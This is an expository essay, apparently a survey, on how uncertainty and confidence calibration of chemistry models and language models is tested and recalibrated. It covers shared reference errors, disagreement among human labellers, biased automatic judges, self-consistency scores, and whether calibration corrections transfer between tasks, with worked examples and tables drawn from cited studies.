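Suppose a model's errors have variance 1, and it correctly states u = 1 for every case. The reference is a larger simulation based on the same physical assumptions. Those assumptions cause an error with variance 0.64, which the model and the reference have in common, and the reference has no other error. The rest of the model's error is independent of it. In the difference R − V the common part cancels:

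variance of (R − V) = 1 − 0.64 = 0.36

The mean squared z-score is therefore 0.36 instead of the 1 it would be against the truth, so correct uncertainties look 1.67 times too large. If the tester shrinks them to fit, every u becomes 0.6, and the mean squared z-score against the truth rises to 1/0.36 = 2.8.

The ISO guide's rule for correlated errors would give the right answer here with a correlation of 0.8, but estimating that correlation requires knowing both errors, which can't be calculated without the true answer.

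Much of the evidence about calibration in chemistry comes from tests against calculated rather than measured values. The atomization energies in QM9, for example, are the results of quantum-chemical calculations. A network trained on these energies also learns their errors, and a test on more QM9 molecules cannot reveal them. Its uncertainties may be well calibrated for the calculated energies, but someone who wants to know what a laboratory would measure has to add the error of the calculation, and needs experimental data to estimate it.

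Adding a third source seems to help. If estimates A, B and C have independent errors, the variance of each difference is the sum of two error variances, and one can solve for each of them:

variance of A's error = ½ [var(A − B) + var(A − C) − var(B − C)]

Timekeeping laboratories rate clocks this way when none of them is good enough to serve as the standard. The method depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose all three error variances are 1, but the errors of A and B share a component with variance 0.64. The difference A − B then has variance 0.72, and the other two differences each have variance 2. The formula gives 0.36 for A and for B, and 1.64 for C, so C looks much worse than the other two even though all three have the same error variance.

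### People who disagree about the answer

For many tasks the reference answer is a human judgement, such as whether a review is sarcastic or whether one sentence follows from another. People often disagree about such questions, and a test set usually records only the majority's answer.

Suppose that 60% of people would call a certain kind of sentence sarcastic and 40% would not, and that a model gives "sarcastic" a confidence of 60%. That looks like a perfect description of human opinion. Whether it passes a calibration test depends on how many people labelled each sentence:

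| People per sentence | Share of sentences with the majority label "sarcastic" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 5 | 68% |
| 101 | 98% |

The model is calibrated when one person labels each sentence, but it looks underconfident by 38 percentage points when 101 people do, and a model that gave near-certain predictions would score better. More careful labelling therefore makes the test worse if the aim is to match what people think.

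Baan and colleagues argued in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (2022) that calibration against the majority label is theoretically unsound for tasks of this kind. They proposed comparing the model's probabilities with the distribution of human judgements for each item instead. This also narrows the second gap. If 100 people label the same sentence, the share who choose each label directly estimates the probability the model should have given it, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points for a 60% share.

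The proposal assumes that people disagree because the question is ambiguous, rather than because some of them are wrong. If four of ten radiologists miss a fracture on a scan, the bone is still broken, and a model that gives the fracture a 60% probability has learned how often radiologists detect it. The majority label is a better reference in this case, and a follow-up scan would be better still. But if the question is how long a steel bar is at an unstated temperature, there is no single correct answer, so a majority vote can't settle it. The labels look the same in both cases, so someone who understands the task has to decide whether the disagreement comes from error or ambiguity.

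Chen and colleagues argue that people can check the text a model writes freely against a truth, despite critics' objection that such text has no single correct version. They note that people can phrase a treatment plan in many ways, but the dose it recommends is either safe or toxic. They suggest splitting a text into separate factual claims and checking each against outside sources. This works well for doses and court cases, but it doesn't solve the problem for the sarcastic sentences.

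### Automatic judges of correctness

Checking a language model's answers by hand is slow, so researchers usually use a program instead. The program may compare each answer with a reference text or may itself be a language model. Any mistakes it makes in grading then affect the results of the calibration test.

If the judge is wrong about 10% of answers at random, it passes 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Among answers with a well-calibrated confidence of 90%, the share that it marks correct is

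0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

At 90% confidence, the model looks overconfident by 8 percentage points. If the true share of correct answers is a, the measured share is 0.1 + 0.8a, so answers with 50% confidence are unaffected and those with 10% confidence appear to be right 18% of the time. A perfectly calibrated model's reliability diagram therefore becomes too flat, like that of a model whose confidences are too extreme.

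If the judge's error rate e is known, the true share can be recovered as (observed share − e)/(1 − 2e), which turns 0.82 back into 0.90. To estimate e, people must check a sample of the judge's decisions. With 200 checks, an error rate of 10% has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, and the corrected share has about the same standard error. The formula also assumes that the judge makes mistakes equally often on right and wrong answers, whatever the model's confidence.

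That last assumption often fails. A common program counts an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score, which depends on the longest sequence of words it shares with the reference answer, exceeds 0.3. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "The capital of France is the city of Paris" shares one of its nine words and scores 0.2, so the program marks it wrong. It marks longer answers wrong more often, even when they are right. Many uncertainty scores also depend on length. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so if each part has a probability of 95%, an answer of five parts has a probability of 77% and one of twenty parts has a probability of 36%.

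*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that when the judge and the uncertainty score share a bias, the AUROC shifts in a consistent direction rather than just becoming noisier. The comparison then favours some methods for a reason unrelated to correctness.

A small example shows how large the shift can be. Take 100 short and 100 long answers, and let half of each be right. An uncertainty score gives all short answers high confidence and all long ones low confidence, so it carries no information about correctness, and its true AUROC is 0.5. The judge is always right about short answers but rejects half of the correct long ones. It therefore counts 50 short and 25 long answers as correct. Among the 75 × 125 = 9,375 pairs of one "right" and one "wrong" answer, the right one has higher confidence in 3,750 and equal confidence in 4,375:

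AUROC = (3,750 + 4,375/2) / 9,375 = 0.63

A useless score now appears informative, and a larger test set would only make the wrong figure more precise. If the judge had made the same number of mistakes but they were unrelated to length, the AUROC would have stayed at 0.5.

Length is the most severe such bias and already affects published benchmarks, according to *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. It is at least easy to measure. Vocabulary and writing style may have the same effect when one language model states its confidence and another judges its answers, and these biases are much harder to detect. Chen and colleagues also reproduce a finding that the ranking of uncertainty methods changes with the score an answer needs to count as correct.

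One proposal is to test every method first on tasks where answers can be checked without a judge, such as programming tasks where one can run the code, or mathematics problems with a fixed final answer. This is a good way to find methods that don't work, but a method that passes may still fail on medical questions.

### A model that agrees with itself

The easiest substitute requires no reference answer. An evaluator asks a language model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and treats agreement among the answers as a sign that they are right.

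Semantic entropy is a well-known measure of this kind. A second model sorts the sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France" count as the same answer. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the different meanings,

U = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

When ten answers all have the same meaning, U is 0, even if the answers are wrong. When they split evenly between two meanings, U is 0.69.

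Chen and colleagues describe the main uncertainty methods for language models as clustering, which sorts items into groups by similarity without information about which groups are correct. Such methods measure how stable a model's answers are. A model that has learned something false may repeat it every time, so its measured uncertainty is low even though the answer is wrong, which they call a confident hallucination.

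They add evidence that the methods measure different things. On a set of school science questions, they compared the 10% that each method rated most uncertain. For semantic entropy and P(true), which asks the model whether its own answer is true, the overlap was 0.08, meaning that 8% of the questions on at least one list were on both. If each list had 100 questions out of 1,000, about 15 would be on both, compared with 10 by chance. The results also depend on settings. When randomness is set to zero, every sample is the same, and the AUROC of a sampling-based method often falls to 0.5.

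The word "clustering" fits P(true) poorly, because P(true) involves a single answer and a single probability. Chen and colleagues support the term with a plot in which high and low values of P(true) come from different regions of the model's internal states. But the model computes P(true) from those states, so we should expect some separation.

The paper also reports replies to its main argument. One is that an uncertainty measure should describe what the model believes, and that a false belief is a fault of the model, not the measure. This position is consistent, but it does little to help a user decide whether to trust an answer. A better reply is that agreement separates right from wrong answers fairly well on standard benchmarks, and that a warning is useful if it catches most errors.

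Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions ten times each. On 600 of them all ten answers agree, and 90% of those are right. On the other 400 the answers vary, and half are right. Assigning 90% confidence to full agreement and 50% to the rest gives calibrated confidences with an AUROC of 0.75. So agreement can support calibrated confidence even though it does not measure truth. But the 90% came from checking the answers, and all ten could have agreed just as often if only 60% had been right. Also, 60 of the 260 errors are in the group with full agreement, where no measure of agreement can separate them from the 540 right answers.

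Chen and colleagues are therefore right about what agreement measures, though it can still be useful, as their critics say. The remaining dispute is over how many errors are stable, which varies by model and kind of question. They suggest measuring this directly by letting a warning system reject fewer than one in a thousand right answers and counting how many errors it still catches. In the example it would catch none, because every warning would have to come from the group in which half the answers are right.

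Rožanec, Bizjak and colleagues (2022), in *Active Learning and Novel Model Calibration Measurements for Automated Visual Inspection*, rely on the model even more directly. Their model sorts photographs of logos printed on Philips shavers into good, double and interrupted prints. To measure calibration without labels, they treat the class to which the model assigns the highest probability as the correct one. They report that their six new measures capture information that otherwise requires real labels.

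The labels are right if the program never confuses the classes, and a good inspection system on a steady production line may come close. But calibration depends on how often the program is wrong, which this method assumes to be zero. With such labels, an ordinary ECE would be 20 percentage points for a program that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence, and zero for one that always reports 100% confidence. Measures of this kind may show that a program's outputs have changed since last month, but not whether its predictions at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time.

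### Whether agreement can stand in for truth

All these substitutes raise the question of what agreement between results establishes if nobody can compare a result with the truth. Philosophers of measurement have asked the same question about physics.

Grégis starts from the ISO guide's position that true values are unknowable and considers the natural rule that errors should stay within the stated bounds at least as often as promised. Later measurements can refute a laboratory's claim to have followed this rule but, as with von Clarmann and colleagues' uncertainty budgets, cannot prove it. Grégis therefore proposes reading a stated uncertainty as an inference about only the errors that someone has identified.

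That accurately describes what a laboratory can know, but it would excuse nearly any overconfidence. The uncertainties of 1935 to 1941 may have been reasonable for the known errors, but they were still too small by a factor of two. A user needs to know how large the unidentified errors tend to be. Records like Bailey's make it possible to estimate this roughly for whole fields, but not for a single result.

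In *Uncertainty*, Beauchemin and Staley (2026) argue that the essential part of assessing uncertainty is a critical search for whatever could have changed the result, and that this search can be valuable even if it doesn't produce a number. When Hippolyte Fizeau measured the speed of light in 1849 by shining a beam through a spinning toothed wheel, he published no uncertainty, but he averaged 28 measurements and varied the aperture, the distance and the speed of the wheel to see whether the result changed. Alfred Cornu repeated the experiment 27 years later and spent 75 pages on possible errors in the method. He argued that each source of error was small enough to allow the 0.1% precision he had aimed for, then used that target as his uncertainty, reporting 300,400 ± 300 km/s.

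Cornu's value was 608 km/s too high, an error twice his stated limit. A thorough search for errors therefore doesn't guarantee a calibrated uncertainty, but it does help others judge how much evidence agreement with the result would provide. In 1728, James Bradley had derived the speed of light from the apparent motion of stars, which required astronomical assumptions. Fizeau designed an experiment that needed none of them, so a fault in the astronomy can't be the common cause of any agreement between the two methods. Two language models trained on much the same text, however, can easily agree because that text contains a false statement.

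Every method without labels has to assume something about the errors that its estimates share, because comparing the estimates with each other can't reveal those errors, however many measurements, simulations or sampled answers one collects. One can assume that the shared error is zero, or argue from how the estimates are made that it must be small.

One can also measure the rate of stable errors, meaning wrong answers that a model gives consistently, on a small sample of cases with known answers. This often takes less work than people expect. If someone checks 100 randomly chosen answers on which a model fully agreed with itself and finds no mistakes, the rate of stable errors among such answers is below 3%, with 95% confidence. If ten of the 100 are wrong, the rate is probably between 5% and 18%, and a confidence of 99% for such answers is clearly too high.

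## Using a calibration from one task on another

Someone who has checked a sample of predictions can use it to correct the stated uncertainties of the rest. A correction worked out on a task with known answers works on another task only if uncertainties and errors are related in the same way on both, which often isn't the case. When it is, reusing the correction avoids the considerable work of checking a new sample.

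### How recalibration works

The simplest correction for standard uncertainties is a single multiplier,

k = √mean(Z²)

If the mean squared z-score is 2.25, the uncertainties are too small by a factor of 1.5 overall, and multiplying them all by 1.5 brings the mean to 1. Multiplying them all by the same number doesn't change their ratios, so it cannot correct uncertainties that are assigned to the wrong cases.

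Temperature scaling does something similar for confidences. A classifier or language model computes a number z_i, called a logit, for each possible output i and converts the logits to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every logit by a constant τ:

p_i = exp(z_i/τ) / sum of exp(z_j/τ) over all outputs j

A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With two options and τ = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%.

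Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, used this method to study when language models decline to answer. They turned SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, into a four-option test. They chose the τ that gave the lowest ECE (the average gap between confidence and the share correct) on 1,000 questions, then applied it to another 1,000 from the same set. They also state that temperature scaling cannot change the AUROC (the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one) because it keeps the confidences in the same order. This always holds with two options but can fail with four. If a model gives one option 55% and the others 15% each, τ = 2 lowers its confidence to 39%. If it splits another question evenly between two options, its confidence stays at 50%, so the second question now has the higher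 confidence.

Platt scaling has two constants. It works with log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which are 0 at a probability of 50% and positive above it:

corrected log-odds = a × raw log-odds + b

The slope a makes confidences more or less extreme, as a temperature does, and the shift b moves them all up or down.

Isotonic regression sorts the answers by confidence and merges neighbouring groups wherever the share correct falls as confidence rises. Suppose equal numbers of answers have confidences of 70%, 80% and 90%, and 60%, 75% and 70% of them are right, respectively. The method merges the upper two groups, so 70% becomes 60%, and both 80% and 90% become 72.5%. Because it doesn't assume a formula, it can fit any rising curve, but it requires estimating more from the data than a method with one or two constants.

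Conformal prediction corrects intervals using cases with known errors. Given 99 such cases, one divides the size of each error by its stated uncertainty, |E|/u, and takes the 90th smallest ratio, q. For a new prediction V with stated uncertainty u, the interval V ± q·u then has at least 90% coverage on average, whatever the shape of the error distribution. The guarantee requires the new case to come from the same source as the 99 old ones, so that any of the 100 was equally likely to be the new one.

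Within a single task, these corrections can work very well. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) tested five open language models on three sets of mathematical word problems. One of their confidence scores was the average probability of the tokens, or pieces of text, in the final answer. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSMHard, a difficult set, this score had an ECE of 0.622. Temperature scaling reduced it to 0.091 and isotonic regression to 0.064. Isotonic regression lowered this score's ECE by 38% to 96% in all 15 combinations of model and problem set. The corrections help less when a score is already fairly well calibrated. For a smaller Llama model on an easier set, isotonic regression raised the ECE of P(True), the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, from 0.055 to 0.076, though chance could explain that difference.

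### Why a correction belongs to its task

Suppose a model's uncertainties need a multiplier of 1.5 on one task and 0.8 on another. Applying the 1.5 to the second task makes every uncertainty there 1.5/0.8 = 1.9 times too large and gives a mean squared z-score of 0.28. Without the correction, the uncertainties would be only 1.25 times too large.

Conformal intervals have the same problem, since q is also a multiplier. If errors are normally distributed, 90% intervals calibrated on the first task would cover 99.8% of cases on the second, while those calibrated on the second would cover 62% of cases on the first.

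The uncertainties of the network that predicted atomization energies were about right over the whole test set but too large for light molecules. A chemist who used the network only on light molecules would therefore need a new correction, even though the network, the property and the source of the reference values were the same.

For confidences, Bayes' rule shows what happens when only the difficulty changes. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on one task, and that among answers with a certain score, 90% are right. The odds of being right are 4 to 1 overall and 9 to 1 at this score, so the score multiplies the odds by 9/4 = 2.25. This factor is the likelihood ratio, which says how much more common the score is among right answers than among wrong ones:

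odds at this score = likelihood ratio × overall odds

On a harder task the model is right only 40% of the time, so the overall odds are 2 to 3. If the likelihood ratio is still 2.25, the odds at this score are 2.25 × 2/3 = 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. A correction from the easier task would still give these answers a confidence of 90%. Other scores change too:

| Share correct at this score, easier task | Share correct at the same score, harder task |
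|---|---|
| 95% | 76% |
| 90% | 60% |
| 80% | 40% |
| 50% | 14% |

The AUROC is the same on both tasks because the mixture of scores among right answers has not changed, nor has the mixture among wrong answers. It therefore does not show that the confidences have become far too high.

In log-odds the change is the same at every score, ln(4) − ln(2/3) = 1.79, so someone using Platt scaling could keep the slope a and lower the shift b by 1.79. The constants that Ma and colleagues fitted to P(True) can be used to test this on real models. GSM8K is a standard set of grade-school problems, and GSMHard contains similar problems with much larger numbers. All five models did worse on GSMHard. If only the difficulty had changed, the slopes would match and the shift would fall by the difference between the log-odds of the two accuracies.

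| Model | Accuracy, GSM8K and GSMHard | Slopes | Fall in fitted shift | Fall expected from Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82%, 35% | 0.53, 0.57 | 2.22 | 2.16 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78%, 26% | 0.65, 0.79 | 2.43 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-4B | 94%, 70% | 0.18, 0.11 | 1.88 | 1.86 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 65%, 32% | 0.054, 0.065 | 1.75 | 1.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96%, 81% | 0.39, 0.52 | 2.92 | 1.68 |

For the first three models the agreement is very close, so most of the change in the correction reflects the change in accuracy. Temperature scaling has no shift term, so it cannot make this adjustment.

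Language-model agents, which work through a task in many steps and use tools such as web search, provide a more extreme case. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) predict whether an agent will succeed from 48 features of its token probabilities during the task, such as the uncertainty at the first and last steps. They fitted a calibrator on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, and applied it unchanged to HLE (Humanity's Last Exam), a set of extremely hard questions. It separated successes from failures about as well as a calibrator fitted on HLE itself (AUROC 0.645 against 0.644), but its predicted probabilities were much further from the actual success rates (ECE 0.504 against 0.031).

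Zhang and colleagues attribute this failure to the difference between multiple-choice and open-ended reasoning. But the AUROC did not fall, so a change in the success rate is a simpler explanation. The calibrator fitted on HLE had a Brier score (the mean squared gap between forecast and outcome) of 0.09, about what one gets by always forecasting 10% for something that happens 10% of the time. So agents probably succeeded on roughly one HLE question in ten, far less often than on MMLU-Pro.

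### When the score itself stops working

Correcting for difficulty is enough only if the score distinguishes right answers from wrong ones as well as it did on the original task. If the score in the example is only 1.2 times as common among right answers as among wrong ones on the harder task, an answer with that score has a 44% chance of being right, not 60%. If a high score is less common among right answers than among wrong ones, it is evidence of a mistake.

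Srey, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, found such reversals. They tested ten uncertainty scores on TriviaQA (general knowledge), SciQ (science) and PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. These are the AUROCs of three scores for the model Qwen-3-4B:

| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
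| Probability of the whole answer | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.82 |

On TriviaQA a right answer usually has a higher probability than a wrong one, but on PopQA the wrong answer has the higher probability two times out of three. Any correction fitted on TriviaQA that increases with probability would therefore usually give PopQA's wrong answers the higher confidence. P(True) works best on PopQA but is almost useless on SciQ, so switching to it does not solve the problem on every dataset.

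Srey and colleagues call the weak link between a score and correctness "proxy failure", and prove a limit on how useful such a score can be. If I is the mutual information between score and correctness, meaning how much the score reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right, and p is the share of right answers, then

|AUROC − 0.5| ≤ √(I / (2p(1 − p)))

When half the answers are right, a score that fully determines whether an answer is right has 0.69 nats of information about correctness. A score with only 0.01 nats must have an AUROC between 0.36 and 0.64.

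They also prove that the entropy of a model's next-word probabilities can carry almost no such information. They construct a model that picks either a right or a wrong name at one point in its answer and then continues with equal fluency. The proof shows that this can happen, but not how often, so the measured AUROCs are better evidence that scores fail in practice.

A reversed score still contains information. Srey and colleagues trained a small neural network on labelled PopQA answers to convert the probability of the whole answer into a confidence, and the AUROC rose from 0.33 to 0.69. The network could assign lower confidence to higher scores, which temperature scaling and isotonic regression cannot do.

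### What differs between tasks

A confidence score and the label a grading program gives an answer are both measurable proxies for whether the answer is correct. A correction links the score to the label, so changing either can make the correction wrong.

Tasks can differ in what counts as an error. Ma and colleagues graded answers with a program that looked for a number after a particular marker. DeepSeek-R1-8B had learned to put its answers in a box instead, which Ma and colleagues think is the main reason it scored lower than in other reports. A correction fitted to these results would partly reflect how often the model used the wrong format, which doesn't matter when a person reads the answers. Zhang and colleagues used a language model as the judge, and it agreed with human experts on 90% to 95% of the answers they checked. The same problem arises in chemistry when a multiplier is based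 on comparisons with calculated energies but then used for predictions of laboratory measurements.

A model's stated confidence also depends on when it is asked. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models how likely they were to solve a problem, let them solve it, and then asked how likely their answer was to be right. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, asking afterwards raised the AUROC from 0.50 to 0.79 on mathematics but lowered it from 0.77 to 0.70 on logic problems. A correction fitted to confidence stated before answering may therefore not suit confidence stated afterwards, even for the same model and questions.

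The signs of difficulty also vary by task, as Zhang and colleagues found when they examined which features their calibrators relied on. For SimpleQA, where an agent typically searches and then summarises, the important features came from all parts of the process. For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that need long reasoning, the calibrator relied mostly on the agent's token probabilities at the start and end. Low token probabilities in the last step are therefore stronger evidence of failure on some tasks than on others.

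### Moving between sets of questions

Researchers first studied this problem systematically with image classifiers. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers on images with increasing blur, noise and other damage. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images worked well on clean images but worse as the damage grew. Ensembles of networks stayed better calibrated, though their calibration also got worse. The problem is broader for language models, because one model does many different tasks.

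Srey and colleagues tested whether corrections carry over between their three question sets. For the model Ministral-3-8B, they fitted a small network to correct each of the ten scores on one set and used it unchanged on the other two. The figures below are ECEs averaged over the ten scores.

| Correction fitted on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SciQ | Tested on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
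| TriviaQA | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| SciQ | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| PopQA | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Every correction fitted on one question set reduced the ECE on another. The average reduction was 0.14, compared with 0.22 for corrections fitted on the same set. Corrections transferred well between TriviaQA and SciQ, but transfer to or from PopQA was mostly weaker, which Srey and colleagues attribute to PopQA's obscure subjects.

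No correction is a fairly weak baseline, because several of the ten scores, such as entropy, were not meant to be probabilities, and almost any fitted rule would bring them closer to the share of right answers. On PopQA, the SciQ correction improved the ECE but lowered the average AUROC by 0.06, so it made the confidences more realistic overall but worse at picking out mistakes.

Ma and colleagues got less encouraging results with GSM8K and GSMHard. They fitted isotonic regression to the average probability that the models gave the tokens in the final answer. These token scores are meant to be probabilities, at least of the next token.

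| Model and test set | ECE with no correction | Fitted on the same set | Fitted on the other set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.166 | 0.056 | 0.355 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSMHard | 0.622 | 0.064 | 0.413 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 0.062 | 0.019 | 0.304 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSMHard | 0.298 | 0.077 | 0.264 |

They describe the transfer as strongly asymmetric because corrections from the easy set helped on the hard one, while corrections from the hard set made calibration worse on the easy one. But the errors that remain after transfer are similar in both directions, 0.36 and 0.41 for Llama and 0.30 and 0.26 for Qwen. The asymmetry comes mostly from how miscalibrated the models were before correction. Llama's average confidence was about 99% on GSM8K, where its accuracy was 82%, and 97% on GSMHard, where its accuracy was 35%. Almost any correction that lowers a confidence of 97% will help when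 only 35% of answers are right. The correction from GSM8K lowered Llama's confidence on GSMHard to about 76%, which was still far too high.

Temperature scaling was less predictable. For Qwen, the temperature from GSMHard slightly improved the ECE on GSM8K, from 0.062 to 0.051. For Llama, it raised the ECE from 0.166 to 0.379, although the best temperatures for the two sets, 1.8 and 2.4, look fairly similar. This is likely because a language model spreads its probability over many thousands of tokens, so a small rise in temperature can move a lot of probability to tokens that were each very unlikely.

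Kale tested whether a predictor could transfer between whole kinds of reasoning. It used a model's hidden states, the numbers that the model computes internally while it processes a question, to predict before the model answered whether the answer would be right. Five open models answered questions from nine sets, three each for factual recall, logic and mathematics. These are the average ECEs with 500 training examples:

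| Predictor tested on | ECE |
|---|---|
| New questions from the same set | 0.19 |
| Another set in the same domain | 0.27 |
| A set in a different domain | 0.56 |

The last figure stayed between 0.56 and 0.63 and didn't improve steadily with more training examples. Kale concludes that the predictors transfer within domains but not between them.

Differences in difficulty cannot explain this failure. Kale chose the questions so that accuracy on every set was between 35% and 65%. A forecaster who said 50% every time would therefore have had an ECE of at most 0.15. An ECE of 0.56 requires extreme confidences that are very often wrong. The hidden states for a new domain probably lie outside the range the predictor was trained on, where a linear formula can give almost any value.

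The constant forecaster would also have scored better than the 0.19 for new questions from the same set. The predictors are still useful because they can rank answers, which the constant forecaster cannot do. But they weren't well calibrated even on familiar material, and the claim that they transfer within a domain means only that they did better there than simpler predictors.

### Two ways of reporting confidence

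One can ask a language model to state its confidence as a number, such as "75% sure", or to choose which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. If a model used a single internal estimate of its chance of being right for both tasks, training it on one should improve its performance on the other.

Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, tested this with GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B. They fine-tuned the models (trained them further) rather than correcting the confidence numbers afterwards. For each training question, they sampled several answers from a model and measured how often the most common one occurred. They then found how often answers with that level of agreement were correct, and trained the model to state this share as its confidence. When the model had to compare two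 questions, they trained it to choose the one on which its answers agreed more.

Training on numerical confidence worked well for the kinds of questions used in training. On GSM8K, the ECE of GPT-4.1-mini fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76. The low ECE depended on the step that used the true answers. When Steyvers and colleagues taught the model to report its raw agreement instead, the ECE on GSM8K was 0.37, although the AUROC was just as good.

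Neither skill carried over to the other. After training only on comparisons, GPT-4.1-mini's numerical confidences on three new sets of questions showed no overall change in ECE, and their AUROC fell by 0.02, which could be chance. After training only on numerical confidence, the model was no better at choosing the question that it would answer correctly. Training on both together helped more:

| New question set | ECE before training | Trained on numbers | Trained on comparisons | Trained on both |
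|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| MetaMedQA (medicine) | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| LegalBench (law) | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.15 |

Every kind of training made calibration worse on TruthfulQA, although training on numbers raised the AUROC there from 0.67 to 0.73. The confidences became better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their overall level did not match the accuracy, as with the agents on HLE.

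Steyvers and colleagues infer that a model learns the two skills as distinct routines rather than as two uses of one signal. That is plausible, but fine-tuning might instead mainly teach a model how to fill in a particular kind of answer, in which case the experiment would reveal little about the process behind the answers. Joint training was also only partly successful, since Llama scored 0.66 on comparisons after joint training and 0.69 after training on comparisons alone. Whichever explanation is right, a good result for one way of reporting confidence is not evidence about another, so both need testing if both will be used.

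### Training one calibrator on many tasks

A calibrator trained on one task can fail on another, but one trained on many tasks might learn what they have in common. Zhang and colleagues first applied calibrators trained on one task to another. The table compares the version that keeps only the most useful features with a calibrator of the same type fitted on the target task.

| From | To | ECE, transferred | ECE, fitted on target | AUROC, transferred | AUROC, fitted on target |
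|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | HotpotQA | 0.070 | 0.082 | 0.732 | 0.729 |
| SimpleQA | StrategyQA | 0.064 | 0.055 | 0.681 | 0.665 |
| SimpleQA | GPQA | 0.304 | 0.102 | 0.629 | 0.706 |
| MMLU-Pro | MATH500 | 0.081 | 0.048 | 0.792 | 0.816 |
| MMLU-Pro | StrategyQA | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.689 | 0.665 |

A calibration from factual questions transferred well to HotpotQA, whose factual questions take several steps, but poorly to GPQA, where both the level and the ranking were worse. A calibration from MMLU-Pro transferred better to StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, than to the mathematics problems of MATH500, although all the sources and targets in the last two rows involve reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because MMLU-Pro and StrategyQA both have short answers. Similar success rates would have the same effect, so we can't tell from this result alone which kinds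 of tasks can share a calibration.

They then trained a general calibrator on seven sets of tasks and tested it on an eighth, GAIA, which requires planning and tool use. The general calibrator had a better ECE than a calibrator trained on GAIA (0.118 against 0.142), but a worse Brier score (0.245 against 0.233) and a worse AUROC (0.647 against 0.686).

This is a good result for a calibrator that was not trained on GAIA, and much better than the raw probabilities from the agent's last step, which had an ECE of 0.382. But it is weak evidence that general training beats training on the task itself. GAIA's public validation set has only 165 questions. With so few answers in ten bins, even perfect confidences would have an ECE of roughly 0.08 by chance, so a difference of 0.024 is not very meaningful. The calibrator trained on GAIA also had very few training examples. It still has the better Brier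 score, which depends on both calibration and ranking and needs no bins.

### Adapting a correction to the new task

Someone who knows how the new task differs from the old one can adjust the correction accordingly. The available methods need different information about the new task and fail in different ways.

If the tasks differ only in how often each kind of input occurs, one can reweight the old cases. Suppose a calibration set has 100 light molecules with a mean squared z-score of 0.5 and 400 heavy ones with a mean of 1.1, and the new task has four light molecules for every heavy one. Each light case gets a weight of 4 (80% of new cases divided by 20% of old ones) and each heavy case a weight of 0.25. The weighted mean is

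0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.1 = 0.62

so the multiplier is √0.62 = 0.79 instead of the 0.99 from the unweighted data. Reweighting makes the result less precise, because it now depends mostly on the 100 light molecules. The 500 weighted cases are worth only about 154 equally weighted ones. If the old set had no light molecules, no weights could replace them.

Reweighting assumes that each kind of input has the same errors on both tasks, and someone has to choose the features that define a kind. If the chosen features are a word problem's topic and length, GSM8K and GSMHard look the same, and reweighting would change nothing. The features would need to include the size of the numbers.

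A change in difficulty needs a different adjustment. If right and wrong answers each have the same distribution of scores as before, Bayes' rule gives the new confidences from the accuracy on the new task. The average score gives an estimate of that accuracy without labels. For example, if right answers average 0.85 and wrong ones 0.55, an average of 0.70 on a new task means half of the answers there should be right. But the estimate can be wrong if the scores of right or wrong answers change, and when the two score alike, even a small change can cause a large error. Llama's average confidence was almost the same on GSM8K and GSMHard despite a 47-point fall in accuracy, so a small change in how it scored its answers could easily outweigh the effect of that fall on the average.

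Statisticians have adapted conformal intervals in two ways. The first weights the old cases as above when finding q, which restores the promised coverage if the weights are right and errors for each kind of input are unchanged. The second adjusts the intervals as results come in. For 90% intervals, each miss might widen them nine times as much as each hit narrows them, so that the width settles where one case in ten misses. This method needs no assumption about how the data change, but it does need the true values. It therefore suits a weather service, which learns each day's temperature by the next morning, but not a laboratory that never measures most of its predicted molecules. The coverage is also only an average over time, so many easy days with intervals that are too wide can offset a long run of misses during a heatwave.

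Multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups, offers some protection when the task changes. If confidences are calibrated within each group, they stay calibrated on a new task that differs only in its mixture of those groups. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, formed groups from the question's topic and the model's written reasoning. Another language model answered ten questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or corrected an earlier claim.

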